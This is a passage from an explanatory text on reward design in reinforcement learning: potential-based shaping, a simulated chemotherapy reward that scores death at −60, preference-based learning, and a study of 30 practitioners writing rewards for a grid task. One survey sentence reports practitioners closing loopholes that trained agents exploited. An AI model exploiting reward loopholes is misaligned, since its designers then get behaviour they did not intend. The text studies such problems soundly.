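Ng and colleagues also proved that an extra reward without this form changes the optimal policy for some environment and some original reward. Without discounting, for example, an extra reward that doesn't come from a potential can add up to different totals along two routes between the same two states. If the route with the smaller total was originally better by less than the difference between the totals, the extra reward makes the agent switch to the worse route.

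Some extra rewards are harmless even though they are not potential-based. With a bonus of b for each move forward on Klassen's road, a trip forward and back is worth b − 2, so any bonus below 2 leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If the road were one-way, a bonus of any size would. But to be sure of this, the designer has to know the penalty for each move or the layout of the road, whereas a potential-based reward is safe without that knowledge.

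According to the online notes *Reward Shaping*, Ng and colleagues derived the converse under an assumption about which transitions the environment allows, and researchers proved a similar result under weaker assumptions in 2022. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

### The potential at the end of an episode

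When an episode ends in state s_N, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) does not vanish. The agent can influence where and when the episode ends, so this term can change the optimal policy. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two exits, each one step from the start. The first exit has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the start has a potential of 0. The shaped return is 1,000γ for the first exit and 100 + 10γ for the second, so the agent prefers the first exit, despite its reward of 0, whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

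The fix is to set the potential to 0 in whatever state the episode ends in. The exits then give 0 and 100 again. On the road, the last move earns 100 − 9 = 91 instead of 100, and the ride from position 1 returns 97, as it did without shaping. A bicycle that falls over at position 4, ending the run, loses the 9 points it collected on the way.

Grześ had earlier proposed leaving out the extra reward on the last move instead. He shows that this doesn't work, because the states just before the exits can differ in potential in the same way. The rule also covers runs that a time limit cuts off. The state where such a run stops has potential 0 for that run, but it can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it.

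For a constant shift, the same rule supplies the correction that the maze example lacked. The potential is −c/(1 − γ) everywhere except at the end, where it is zero, so the last step earns γc/(1 − γ) on top of c. The total extra reward for that step is c/(1 − γ), the discounted value of receiving c per step forever. With c = 2 and γ = 0.9, that is 20, and the shorter corridor is best again.

For tasks without discounting, the proof also requires that every policy eventually ends the run. Knox says in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that people often overlook the assumptions behind potential-based shaping. Knox's general advice is to write a reward for outcomes first and add shaping separately, if at all. But some experts shape rewards even when the task doesn't need it, as the section on thirty practitioners describes.

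### Choosing the potential

The theorem holds for any potential, including a useless one. The ideal potential would be the value of each state, meaning the return that the best policy gets from there. With this shaping, the best action in every state would have a return of 0 and every other action would have a negative return, so the agent would hardly need to look ahead. But a designer who knew these values would already have solved the task, so in practice designers have to estimate them.

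Ng and colleagues did this for a grid where each step carries a penalty of 1 and a move succeeds 80% of the time, otherwise going in a random direction. A robot heading for the goal advances roughly 0.8 squares per step, so they estimated the value of a state as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8. At a distance of 8 squares, the potential is −10. They also tried half this estimate.

In a second grid, the robot had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. The number of steps left was estimated from the share of these five sub-goals still to be reached. If t is the number of steps needed to reach the goal directly and n is the number of sub-goals reached, the potential is −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5. For t = 40 and two flags collected, this gives −20. Such rough estimates substantially reduced learning time.

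### Shaping as a set of initial estimates

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011), a note first published in 2003, compares two Q-learning agents. The first receives the extra rewards from potential-based shaping. The second does not, but its initial estimate for every action in state s is higher by Φ(s). The note shows that if both agents go through the same experiences, they make exactly the same corrections to their estimates.

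The first agent corrects its estimate Q(s, a) for action a in state s in proportion to the error

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a),

where max Q(s′, ·) is its highest estimate in the next state. The second agent's estimates are Q + Φ, so its error is

r + γ max [Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

Φ(s′) is the same for every action in s′, so it can be taken out of the maximum, which makes the two expressions equal. For example, when the bicycle first moves from position 2 to position 3, the agent with shaping has an error of −1 + 3 = 2. The agent whose estimates start at 3 and 6 also has an error of −1 + 6 − 3 = 2.

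The second agent's estimates stay higher by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state. Most methods of choosing actions, such as picking the highest estimate with occasional random moves, depend only on the differences between the estimates for those actions, so the two agents behave identically with these methods. Wiewiora extends the result to SARSA and to versions of these algorithms with eligibility traces.

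The equivalence explains why shaping is safe for such agents, since with enough experience they correct their initial estimates. It also means that a bad potential can slow them down as much as pessimistic initial values. If the agent stores a separate estimate for every state, Wiewiora recommends setting the initial estimates directly instead of shaping the rewards. This is harder with a neural network, whose initial estimates depend on random weights, so shaping remains useful there.

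### Scaling and shifting the potential

The theorem still holds if the potential is doubled or has a constant added to it, as long as the potential at the end of an episode stays 0. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show how much these changes can affect learning. They look at the first time an agent tries an action, when all its estimates still have the same initial value Q₀. The estimate for that action rises if the total reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀ and falls if it is smaller. Ideally, the estimate rises after a move to a higher potential or into the goal, and falls after any other move.

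On Klassen's road, with initial estimates of 0 and a potential of 0 at the goal, this means a move forward should earn a positive total. If the potential rises by g from one position to the next, a move forward earns g − 1, so g must be greater than 1. With g = 0.5, moves in both directions earn a negative total, and the agent turns to untried actions instead of repeating the good one. But the move into the goal earns 100 − 3g, which is negative when g is above 33. The first success then lowers the estimate for the move that reached the goal. Any g between 1 and 33 meets both conditions.

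Other tasks allow a narrower choice of scale for the potentials. Müller and Kudenko show that when the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the potentials must all lie within a range of 1. With a step penalty and no separate reward at the goal, no scale meets all the conditions.

Their remedy is to shift the potential by b/(γ − 1) in all states except the last, which adds b to every reward before the final step. The best b cancels the step reward and the effect of the initial estimates. With a reward of −1 per step and initial estimates of 0, the best b is 1.

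They tested this with Q-learning on a grid, using the exact distance to the goal for the potential and initial estimates of −1, 0 and 1. With a reward of 1 at the goal, only agents with the matching shift learned the best path within 250,000 steps. With a penalty of 1 per step, even agents with the matching shift learned either very quickly or not at all. At γ = 0.95, this shift lowers every potential by about 20, so an agent receives about 20 when an episode ends, even if the time limit ends it. Some agents kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had been cut off. Each setting had only five training runs.

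The problem did not appear in Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The agents used neural networks, received a reward of −1 per step and used the car's speed as the potential. They solved the task reliably only with shifts of 0 and 1, and did best with 1, the theoretically recommended value.

Discounting causes a further difficulty when each step changes the potential only slightly. Suppose the potential of the simulated bicycle is the number of metres it has advanced towards the goal, and γ is 0.99. At 500 metres, standing still earns 0.99 × 500 − 500 = −5, and a step has to gain more than 5.05 metres to earn a positive reward. If the potential is instead minus the remaining distance, standing still 500 metres from the goal earns +5, and even a small retreat earns a positive reward. Later potentials cancel these rewards, so the optimal policy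 is unchanged, but early in training they give the agent the wrong signals. Grześ found in his 2010 thesis that, with γ = 0.95 and a reward at the goal, agents on a line of 128 states learned with a positive potential but failed to converge with a negative one.

Müller and Kudenko use potentials that grow exponentially, so the gain needed for a positive reward no longer depends on how far the agent has progressed. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, by Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, uses the agent's current value estimates as the potential instead of one designed by hand.

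### Faster learning, slower sorting

An experiment on sorting shows a different cost of shaping. Li, Gimeno and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Generalization and Efficiency in Neural Programs*, trained neural networks to sort lists in as few steps as possible. At each step, the network chooses an instruction, such as swapping two elements, and pays a penalty c. In some runs they added a shaping reward based on h(A), the number of neighbouring pairs in list A that are in the right order. A step that turns A into A′ then earned

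h(A′) − h(A) − c.

For example, swapping the first two elements of 2, 1, 3 raises h from 1 to 2 and earns 1 − c.

With this reward, the networks learned much faster to sort correctly, but they were more likely to get stuck with an inefficient method. None of the networks that beat quicksort, a standard fast algorithm, had used the shaping reward. The best ones learned partly by imitating quicksort and needed 25,635 steps on average for lists of 1,000 elements, compared with quicksort's 27,634. Networks without quicksort as a teacher needed the shaping reward to learn. They also sorted every test list, but took 502,036 steps, about as many as insertion sort, a simple, slow algorithm. The comparison does not isolate the effect of shaping, because only one group had a teacher.

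The shaping reward is not quite potential-based. Li and colleagues used discount factors of 0.99 and 0.999, so the correct form would have been γh(A′) − h(A), with a potential of 0 for the list in which a run ends. Without discounting, the shaping reward would not affect the choice among methods that finish, since all of them raise h by the same total. With discounting, it favors methods that put pairs in order early. At γ = 0.99, putting a pair in order at the first step adds 1 to the return, but doing so 100 steps later adds only 0.37.

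Quicksort starts by separating small elements from large ones and leaves both groups unsorted, so it creates little order early on. In a random list of 50 elements, 24.5 of the 49 neighbouring pairs are in order on average, and an even split raises that only to 25. Insertion sort gains about half a pair with each element it puts in place. This may be why the networks without a teacher learned a method about as slow as insertion sort, though Li and colleagues did not test the explanation.

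Correcting the formula would guarantee that the fastest method is still the optimal policy, but the network might still not find it. Training changes a network's policy a little at a time, so a network that has learned something like insertion sort may have to pass through worse policies before it reaches a better one.

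## A chemotherapy simulation: putting a number on a patient's death

Potential-based shaping keeps the optimal policy of the original reward, which helps only if that reward matches what the designer wants. In medicine, the reward has to put a smaller tumour, side effects and death on a single scale. Zhao and colleagues (2009) faced this problem when they used reinforcement learning to choose monthly doses of chemotherapy for simulated patients, and they scored a patient's death at −60.

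### The simulated patient

Two numbers describe a patient in month t: the tumour size M, and the toxicity W, which measures how far the patient's general health has suffered. The agent chooses a dose D between 0 and 1, the highest acceptable dose. Over the month, the two numbers change by

ΔW = 0.1 × max(M, M₀) + 1.2 × (D − 0.5)

ΔM = 0.15 × max(W, W₀) − 1.2 × (D − 0.5),

where M₀ and W₀ are their values at the start of treatment. A dose above 0.5 works against the tumour and adds to toxicity, and a lower dose does the opposite. A large tumour also raises toxicity, and high toxicity makes the tumour grow. A tumour that reaches size 0 never comes back. The equations don't describe any particular cancer.

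The probability of dying in a given month depends on W and M at the end of that month. It is 1 − exp(−λ), where λ = exp(−4 + W + M). The probability is 12.7% when W and M add up to 2, and 30.8% when they add up to 3.

Because both equations contain the factor 1.2, a higher dose raises toxicity by exactly as much as it shrinks the tumour. So as long as some tumour remains, the dose doesn't change that month's risk of death. The agent has to plan ahead because the dose matters for later months, mainly since the tumour stops growing once it is gone and the doctor can then lower the dose.

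Zhao and colleagues simulated 1,000 patients over six months, with random doses and random starting values between 0 and 2 for tumour size and toxicity, and applied Q-learning to the data. They then tested the learned policy on new patients, 200 per treatment. About 44% survived the six months under the learned policy, compared with 38% under the best constant dose, 0.4, and 0.3% under the maximum dose. One patient, with a tumour size of 1.05 and a toxicity of 0.30, received doses of 1.00, 0.74 and 1.00. The tumour was gone in the third month, and the doses then dropped almost to zero.

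### Four thresholds and eight scores

The agent maximized the undiscounted sum of these monthly scores:

| Event during the month | Score |
|---|---|
| The patient dies | −60, and no other score |
| Toxicity falls by 0.5 or more | 5 |
| Toxicity rises by 0.5 or more | −5 |
| Toxicity changes by less than 0.5 | 0 |
| No tumour remains | 15 |
| The tumour shrinks by 0.5 or more but remains | 5 |
| The tumour grows by 0.5 or more | −5 |
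| The tumour changes by less than 0.5 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues say they penalized death heavily because survival is the main outcome in most large clinical trials, but they give no reason for choosing 60 rather than 40 or 600. In their discussion, they call the choice of reward crucial but write that it is unclear how other numbers would change the treatments. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues go further in *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (2012). They report that Zhao and colleagues had noticed that the choice of reward strongly influenced the results, and they call −60 a rather arbitrary number.

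Under the simulation's equations, toxicity falls by at most 0.6 − 0.1 × M₀ in a month, even with no drug. If the starting tumour size M₀ is above 1, as in about half of the patients, the fall is always less than the required 0.5, so the patient can never earn the 5 points for falling toxicity. A threshold of 0.4 would have made these points available to almost everyone at the start of treatment. For a patient whose tumour has stayed at size 1, a dose of 0.84 incurs a 5-point penalty for toxicity, while a dose of 0.83 incurs none.

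Zhao and colleagues describe the 15 points as a bonus for a cure, but under their definition the patient earns them in every month without a tumour. A cure in the third month therefore adds 60 points by the end of treatment, which is as large as the penalty for a death.

### What 60 points can buy

Suppose one month of treatment remains. A cautious treatment changes neither toxicity nor tumour size by much and carries a 10% risk of death, so its expected reward is 0.9 × 0 − 0.1 × 60 = −6. A stronger treatment shrinks the tumour by 0.5, which earns a survivor 5 points. If its risk of death is p, its expected reward is

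5(1 − p) − 60p = 5 − 65p.

This is more than −6 as long as p is below 11/65, or 16.9%. The agent thus accepts about 7 extra deaths per 100 patients for a somewhat smaller tumour in the survivors. It would accept the same number for a fall in toxicity of 0.5, which also earns 5 points. For a cure it would accept 18 extra deaths. Other penalties lead to other limits:

| Score for death | Highest risk accepted for 5 points | Highest risk accepted for 15 points |
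|---|---|---|
| −20 | 28.0% | 48.6% |
| −60 | 16.9% | 28.0% |
| −600 | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| −6,000 | 10.07% | 10.22% |

Each row is a definite answer to the question of how much risk a smaller tumour is worth.

A patient who dies earlier in the treatment also loses the scores for the remaining months. This adds 45 points to the 60-point penalty for a cured patient with three months of treatment left, but nothing for a patient whose condition would have stayed the same. The reward therefore penalizes death more heavily when the patient is doing well, which probably no one intended.

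### Why no finite penalty means "never"

A designer may want to rule out such trades, so that no improvement justifies any additional risk of death. A larger penalty reduces the risk the agent will accept, but never to zero. If the alternative is safe and scores 0, an agent that can gain 5 points will accept any risk below 5/(5 + N), where N is the penalty. That limit is 7.7% for a penalty of 60 and about five in a million for a penalty of a million.

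The reason is a condition in expected-utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. The theory assigns each outcome a number, its utility, and ranks gambles by their expected utility. This ranking can represent a person's preferences only if those preferences satisfy certain axioms. One of them, continuity, requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

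Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, show that an infinitely bad outcome breaks this axiom. Let A be survival with a small tumour, B survival with a large one and C death. If death is infinitely bad, a gamble between A and C is worse than B if it carries any chance of death. If that chance is zero, the gamble is just A, which is better than B. The gamble is therefore never exactly as good as B, so finite numbers cannot represent the preference.

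Setting the penalty for death to infinity does not help either. An infinite loss kept the robot off the staircase only because the robot could take a safe corridor instead. In the cancer simulation, every dose carries some risk of death, so every policy would have an expected return of minus infinity, and the agent could not distinguish a 1% risk from a 99% risk.

In some tasks a large finite penalty is enough. Suppose the risks of any two policies are either equal or at least 0.1 percentage points apart, and all other scores together can differ by at most 100 points. With a penalty above 100,000, the policy with the lower risk always scores higher. But the designer has to know the smallest difference in risk, and with continuous doses there may be no smallest difference. The learning algorithm would also have to distinguish between estimates in the thousands that differ by 5 points.

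Another solution is to use two numbers. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences which satisfy the other axioms but not continuity can be represented by lists of numbers, ordered like words in a dictionary, by the first entry that differs. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two entries suffice for a single infinitely bad outcome. The agent first minimizes the risk of death, and uses expected reward only to choose between policies with equal risk. Exact ties will be rare in a task like this one, so tumour size and toxicity would hardly ever affect the choice. Some algorithms for such problems therefore allow a little slack in the first entry, but someone has to choose how much.

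### Goals that no step-by-step reward can express

Some other goals can't be expressed by a reward that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, even when no outcome is infinitely bad. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that such goals exist for each of three kinds of goal: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories, where the rankings may be incomplete. One example is to walk across a grid always in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

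A similar goal could arise in medicine. Suppose a patient needs two courses of treatment, each with drug A or drug B. Either drug is fine, but the patient should not get both. The state records only which course is due. Drug A gives a reward of a₁ in the first course and a₂ in the second, and drug B gives b₁ and b₂. The two good plans then return a₁ + a₂ and b₁ + b₂, and the two bad plans return a₁ + b₂ and b₁ + a₂. The good plans' returns add up to the same total as the bad plans' returns, so the good plans can't both beat the bad ones. The problem disappears if the state also records which drug the patient had first.

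Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a given goal and a fully known environment, or reports that none exists. It runs in polynomial time, so it slows only moderately as the problem grows. When they tried it on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, some of the sets were inexpressible under nearly all the conditions they tested.

The "reward hypothesis" of Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, holds that every goal can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a numerical reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, proved exactly when this is true. A step-by-step reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy the four axioms of expected-utility theory and a fifth one about time. According to the fifth axiom, putting the same step before two possible futures multiplies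 the difference between them by a fixed factor, which serves as the discount for that step. Besides continuity, the four standard axioms are:

- Completeness: of any two options, one is better or both are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change their order.

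A common medical goal is to shrink the tumour as much as possible while keeping the risk of death below 5%. This goal violates independence. Suppose treatment P has a 4% risk of death and shrinks the tumour by 0.2, while Q has an 8% risk and shrinks it by 1. P is better because Q exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the patient gets the treatment or a harmless placebo. The risks fall to 2% and 4%, both within the limit, so Q becomes the better choice.

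### Comparing treatments without scores

Fürnkranz and colleagues gave up completeness instead. They used the same simulated patients but replaced the eight scores with a rule for comparing two courses of treatment.

1. If the patient survives one course and not the other, the first is better.
2. If the patient dies in both, the rule does not compare them.
3. If the patient survives both, one course is better only if it is no worse on either of two measures and better on at least one. The measures are the highest toxicity during the six months and the tumour size at the end. If each course is better on one measure, the rule does not compare them.

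The result is a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs unordered. It ranks single trajectories, but the agent needs to compare policies, each of which can lead to many trajectories. With numerical rewards, one would compare average returns. Without numbers, Fürnkranz and colleagues use stochastic dominance, under which one policy is at least as good as another if, for every possible outcome, it is at least as likely to produce that outcome or a better one.

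An example from the paper has four outcomes, which can be read as four ways of surviving:

| Outcome or better | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| High toxicity, large tumour | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Low toxicity, large tumour | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| High toxicity, small tumour | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Low toxicity, small tumour | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The first policy is better because its probability is at least as high in every row. If the second policy had the higher probability in even one row, neither would dominate. A policy is optimal if no other policy dominates it, so a task can have many optimal policies that the framework does not rank.

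### The experiment

Fürnkranz and colleagues trained an agent on 1,000 simulated patients with four possible doses (0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0). To compare two doses for a patient in a given state, they simulated ten pairs of treatments. In each pair, one treatment began with each dose, and both then followed the agent's current policy. If one dose led to the better outcome in significantly more pairs than the other, the comparison became a training example. The agent learned from these examples to rank the four doses in any state. It then followed the new ranking and repeated the process, up to ten times.

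Comparing pairs of actions makes good use of the simulations, because the agent can learn from a state without knowing the best action. In the same paper's Mountain Car experiment with nine actions, a clear best action emerged in only 15% of the sampled states, but at least one pair of actions differed significantly in 54%.

On 200 new patients, Fürnkranz and colleagues compared the learned policy with the four constant doses and with random dosing. No policy beat another on both average toxicity and average tumour size. But assigning each patient at random to one of the constant doses could have beaten random dosing on both measures, but not the learned policy. The learned policy also had the lowest death rate, by a statistically significant margin.

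This shows that an agent can learn a sensible treatment without the eight scores, but not that the treatment is better than one learned with them, because the comparison left out Zhao and colleagues' policy, which had also beaten every constant dose. No doctor took part either, since the computer applied the rule to the simulated toxicity and tumour size.

### Does survival really come first?

The rule puts survival first when it compares two single courses of treatment, but not when it compares risks of death. Suppose 99% of patients survive treatment X with low toxicity and a small tumour, and 1% die. Everyone survives treatment Y, but with high toxicity and a large tumour.

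| Method | Choice |
|---|---|
| Lowest risk of death first | Y |
| Stochastic dominance | No ranking |
| Ten simulated pairs | X, almost always |

Stochastic dominance doesn't rank X and Y because Y has the higher probability of survival and X the higher probability of a good result. In the simulated pairs, X wins whenever the patient survives it, which is 99% of the time. Even if X killed 20% of patients, it would win at least eight of the ten pairs about two times in three. Eight wins are enough for a one-sided test at the paper's significance level of 0.1, so the procedure, which was meant to avoid assigning a number to death, would then rank X above Y despite the 20% risk of death.

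The experiment could hardly reveal this problem. In the simulation, toxicity and tumour size determine the risk of death, so a treatment that is better on both is usually also safer. A real drug that shrinks tumours but occasionally causes a fatal heart attack could be better on both and still carry a higher risk of death.

### The choices that remain

Fürnkranz and colleagues removed the scores and thresholds, but they still had to decide what to measure. Suppose one treatment produces a toxicity of 2.1 in one month and 0.5 in the other five, while another produces 1.5 in all six. The second treatment is better if we compare their highest values, but the first is better if we compare their averages. The paper uses the highest value and does not test other measures.

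The rule also ignores the size of differences. A treatment that halves the tumour but raises the highest toxicity by 0.01 is not comparable with the alternative. Such pairs produce no training examples unless deaths decide them, but the agent must still choose a dose. It ranks all four doses by generalizing from other states, so the learning algorithm, rather than a person, sets the balance between toxicity and tumour size. In the experiment, the learned policy's average toxicity was between that of a constant dose of 0.4 and that of random dosing.

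Fürnkranz and colleagues reply that missing comparisons pose no conceptual problem for their method and only leave it fewer examples to learn from, whereas a numerical reward forces a ranking on every pair. They leave open when preferences between single actions lead to an optimal overall policy. They also call the need for a simulator a strong prerequisite, since a doctor can't treat the same patient twenty times from the same state.

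Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy also avoid committing to one set of weights. Their algorithm handles several reward functions at once and finds all the actions that no other action dominates. Zhao and colleagues suggested working closely with clinical researchers and testing rewards based directly on outcomes such as overall survival. A reward based only on survival needs no weights, but it ignores side effects that don't kill the patient.

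*A clinical decision support system for AI-assisted decision-making in response-adaptive radiotherapy (ARCliDS)*, published in 2023, still uses hand-chosen numbers in its reward. It multiplies the probability of controlling the tumour by the probability of avoiding complications, then adds a bonus if both are good enough. For lung cancer, the bonus is 2 if the probability of control is above 70% and the risk of complications is below 17.2%, or 1 if the probability of control is only above 50% and the risk only below 50%. The product cannot exceed 1, so crossing a threshold can raise the reward more than any improvement between thresholds.

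## A small grid world: thirty practitioners design a reward

The chemotherapy reward was hard to write partly because nobody had stated how much risk to accept for a smaller tumour. But people also have trouble writing rewards when the goal is simple and exactly known. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to write a reward made of four numbers. In some versions of the task, about half of the submitted rewards had the wrong optimal policy.

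In a survey for the same paper, 22 of 24 practitioners (92%) said they had refined their latest reward function by trial and error. They worked at two large companies and two universities, and all had designed a reward within the past year. To judge a reward, 18 watched the agent after training and 15 plotted a performance measure, but only 2 scored example trajectories. When the agent's performance stalled, 13 changed the reward and 11 changed the algorithm or its settings. Seven had rewritten the reward to close a loophole they found the agent exploiting.

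### The Hungry Thirsty task

The task comes from *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009). An agent lives on a small square grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each step it can eat, drink or move to a neighbouring square, though walls block some moves. Eating removes hunger for one step only. A thirsty agent cannot eat, and after it drinks, thirst returns with 10% probability at each step.

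In Booth and colleagues' version, an episode lasts 200 steps, and the task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. The best policy is to eat until thirsty, walk to the water, drink and walk back.

The reward depends only on hunger and thirst, so it consists of four numbers, written here in this order:

[hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, thirsty but not hungry, neither]

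The reward [0, 0, 1, 1] is the task metric itself. It pays 1 for every step without hunger and ignores thirst.

### The reward that teaches best

Singh and colleagues searched 3,240 rewards of this form for the one that led to the most steps without hunger. Their agents used Q-learning on a 6×6 grid and ran for 75,000 consecutive steps. For each reward, they tried several learning rates and amounts of random exploration and kept the best result.

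The winning reward was [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5]. It penalizes a hungry agent by an extra 0.04 for being thirsty, although the goal measure gives no credit for drinking. Only penalties in a narrow range around 0.04 did better than the best reward that ignores thirst. Some other rewards kept the agent free of thirst for much more of its life, but they made this so valuable that the agent ate too rarely.

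Reward functions that gave a positive value when the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suspect this is because initial estimates near zero are not optimistic under such rewards, as with the goal reward in the section on reaching a goal.

In a second experiment, food appeared inside closed boxes, and only in the second half of the agent's life. The best of about 54,000 rewards penalized hunger less when the agent was beside a half-open box. The agent therefore learned to open boxes while they were still empty, and could eat as soon as food appeared.

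*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer article on the same idea by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, defines the optimal reward for a particular agent and range of environments as the one with which that agent does best on a separate measure of the goal. By this definition, a different learning algorithm may need a different reward even if the goal stays the same.

### Thousands of rewards under different settings

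Booth and colleagues measured how much the best reward depends on the algorithm and its settings. They allowed nine values between −1 and 1 for each of the four numbers and excluded rewards that obviously favour drinking over eating, which left 5,196 rewards. For each one, they trained ten Q-learning agents for 2,000 episodes and counted the steps without hunger throughout training, so a reward scored badly if the agent learned slowly, even if it ended with a good policy. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate, trained the agents again and compared the two rankings of the rewards.

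They compared rankings using Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, this is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. For the rankings at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8, tau was 0.07, so they agreed on about 53.5% of pairs, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

A comparison of four algorithms used only 107 rewards, because neural networks take longer to train. Participants in the study described below had written these rewards, and the optimal policy under each was the right one in the easy layouts. The four algorithms were Q-learning, PPO, DDQN and A2C. DDQN is a form of Q-learning that uses neural networks, and A2C adjusts the policy directly, as PPO does.

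| Settings compared | Number of rewards | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
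| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |

The effect can be large for a single reward function. With [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] and γ = 0.8, agents averaged about 47 steps without hunger per episode in 1,000 further training runs, compared with about 6 at γ = 0.99. One possible reason is the common offset described in the first section. Because the reward is −1 at almost every step, the offset is about −5 at γ = 0.8 but about −100 at γ = 0.99.

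With the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], DDQN accumulated 232,055 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, but A2C accumulated only 107. The difference was smaller but still clear in thirty further runs, with about 138,900 steps for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C.

The low correlations come partly from the task rather than the learning process, because the discount factor is part of the task. At γ = 0.5, a meal nine steps away counts for only 0.2% of its value, so some rewards that are sound at 0.99 no longer make the walk worthwhile. The learning rate doesn't change the optimal policy, yet the rankings for the two learning rates were almost as weakly related.

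Chance also affected the rankings, because each place depended on only ten runs. Booth and colleagues repeated the comparisons between top-ranked rewards with 1,000 runs each. In 16 of 18 cases, the reward that had ranked first in a setting beat a top reward from another setting. Both exceptions involved [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], the winner at γ = 0.99, which also beat the top-ranked reward at γ = 0.8 and did as well as the one at γ = 0.5. So at least one reward worked well at all three discount factors. It is the task metric multiplied by 0.55, with 0.05 subtracted at every step, and both changes are harmless when all episodes have the same length.

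### What it means to overfit a reward

In machine learning, a model is overfitted if it matches its training examples closely but does worse on new cases than another model would. Booth and colleagues apply this idea to rewards, using "learning context" to mean the combination of an algorithm, its settings and an environment. A reward is overfitted to one or more contexts if some other reward scores lower on the task metric in those contexts but higher on average over a wider range of contexts.

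Their results for the two learning rates include an example. The scores are average totals of steps without hunger during training, and the last column gives both learning rates equal weight:

| Reward | Learning rate 0.05 | Learning rate 0.25 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | 98,100 | 53,800 | 75,900 |
| [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 0.05] | 87,400 | 76,700 | 82,000 |

The first reward is overfitted to the learning rate of 0.05, because it wins there but loses on average. If the average were taken over the three discount factors instead, the same reward would look robust. Whether a reward counts as overfitted therefore depends on the contexts a designer expects to use.

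Overfitting can mislead researchers who compare algorithms. Suppose they tune a reward for an algorithm, then get worse results after removing one of the algorithm's components. The component may be useful, or the reward may only suit the complete algorithm. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once as an adjustable setting that helps the algorithm learn. In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) found that the best reward often depends on the algorithm's settings, and vice versa, so they propose tuning both together.

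### One hour to write four numbers

For the user study, Booth and colleagues recruited a postdoctoral researcher, 17 PhD students, 5 master's students and 7 advanced undergraduates at four US research universities. All had done research on or with reinforcement learning, or had passed a course that covered it in depth. Each participant chose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and trained at least three agents while thinking aloud. The software plotted the task metric next to the return from the participant's own reward. Five minutes before the hour-long session ended, participants submitted their best combination. They received $40, and those whose agents finished in the top ten were to get another $10.

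Every available algorithm could learn the task from the reward [0, 0, 1, 1], but 97% of the participants shaped the reward instead. Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and only two people tried just one.

Booth and colleagues then checked whether each submitted reward encoded the task. They computed its optimal policy directly from the rules of the grid world, using the participant's discount factor. They then compared the number of steps without hunger under that policy with the number under the policy for [0, 0, 1, 1]. The first 12 participants had worked on a 6×6 grid, but they struggled, so the other 18 got a 4×4 grid.

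| Grid | Right policy with food and water in adjacent corners | Right policy with food and water in opposite corners |
|---|---|---|
| 6×6 | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| 4×4 | 15 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| Both | 25 of 30 (83%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |

Thus 53% of the rewards failed when food and water were far apart. The check involved no learning, so the learning algorithm can't have caused these failures. In some cases, the participant's discount factor may have caused the failure rather than the four numbers. The software put food and water in new random corners for every training run, so a participant who trained only a few agents may have seen mostly easy layouts.

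Many participants also tried but did not submit a reward that would have worked better with another algorithm. Booth and colleagues trained DDQN, PPO and A2C agents on every reward that a participant had tried. They called the submitted reward overfitted if, with at least one of the three algorithms, another reward the participant had tried led to over 20,000 more steps without hunger across 5,000 episodes. Of 22 participants, 15 (68%) had overfitted. One of them had tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031.

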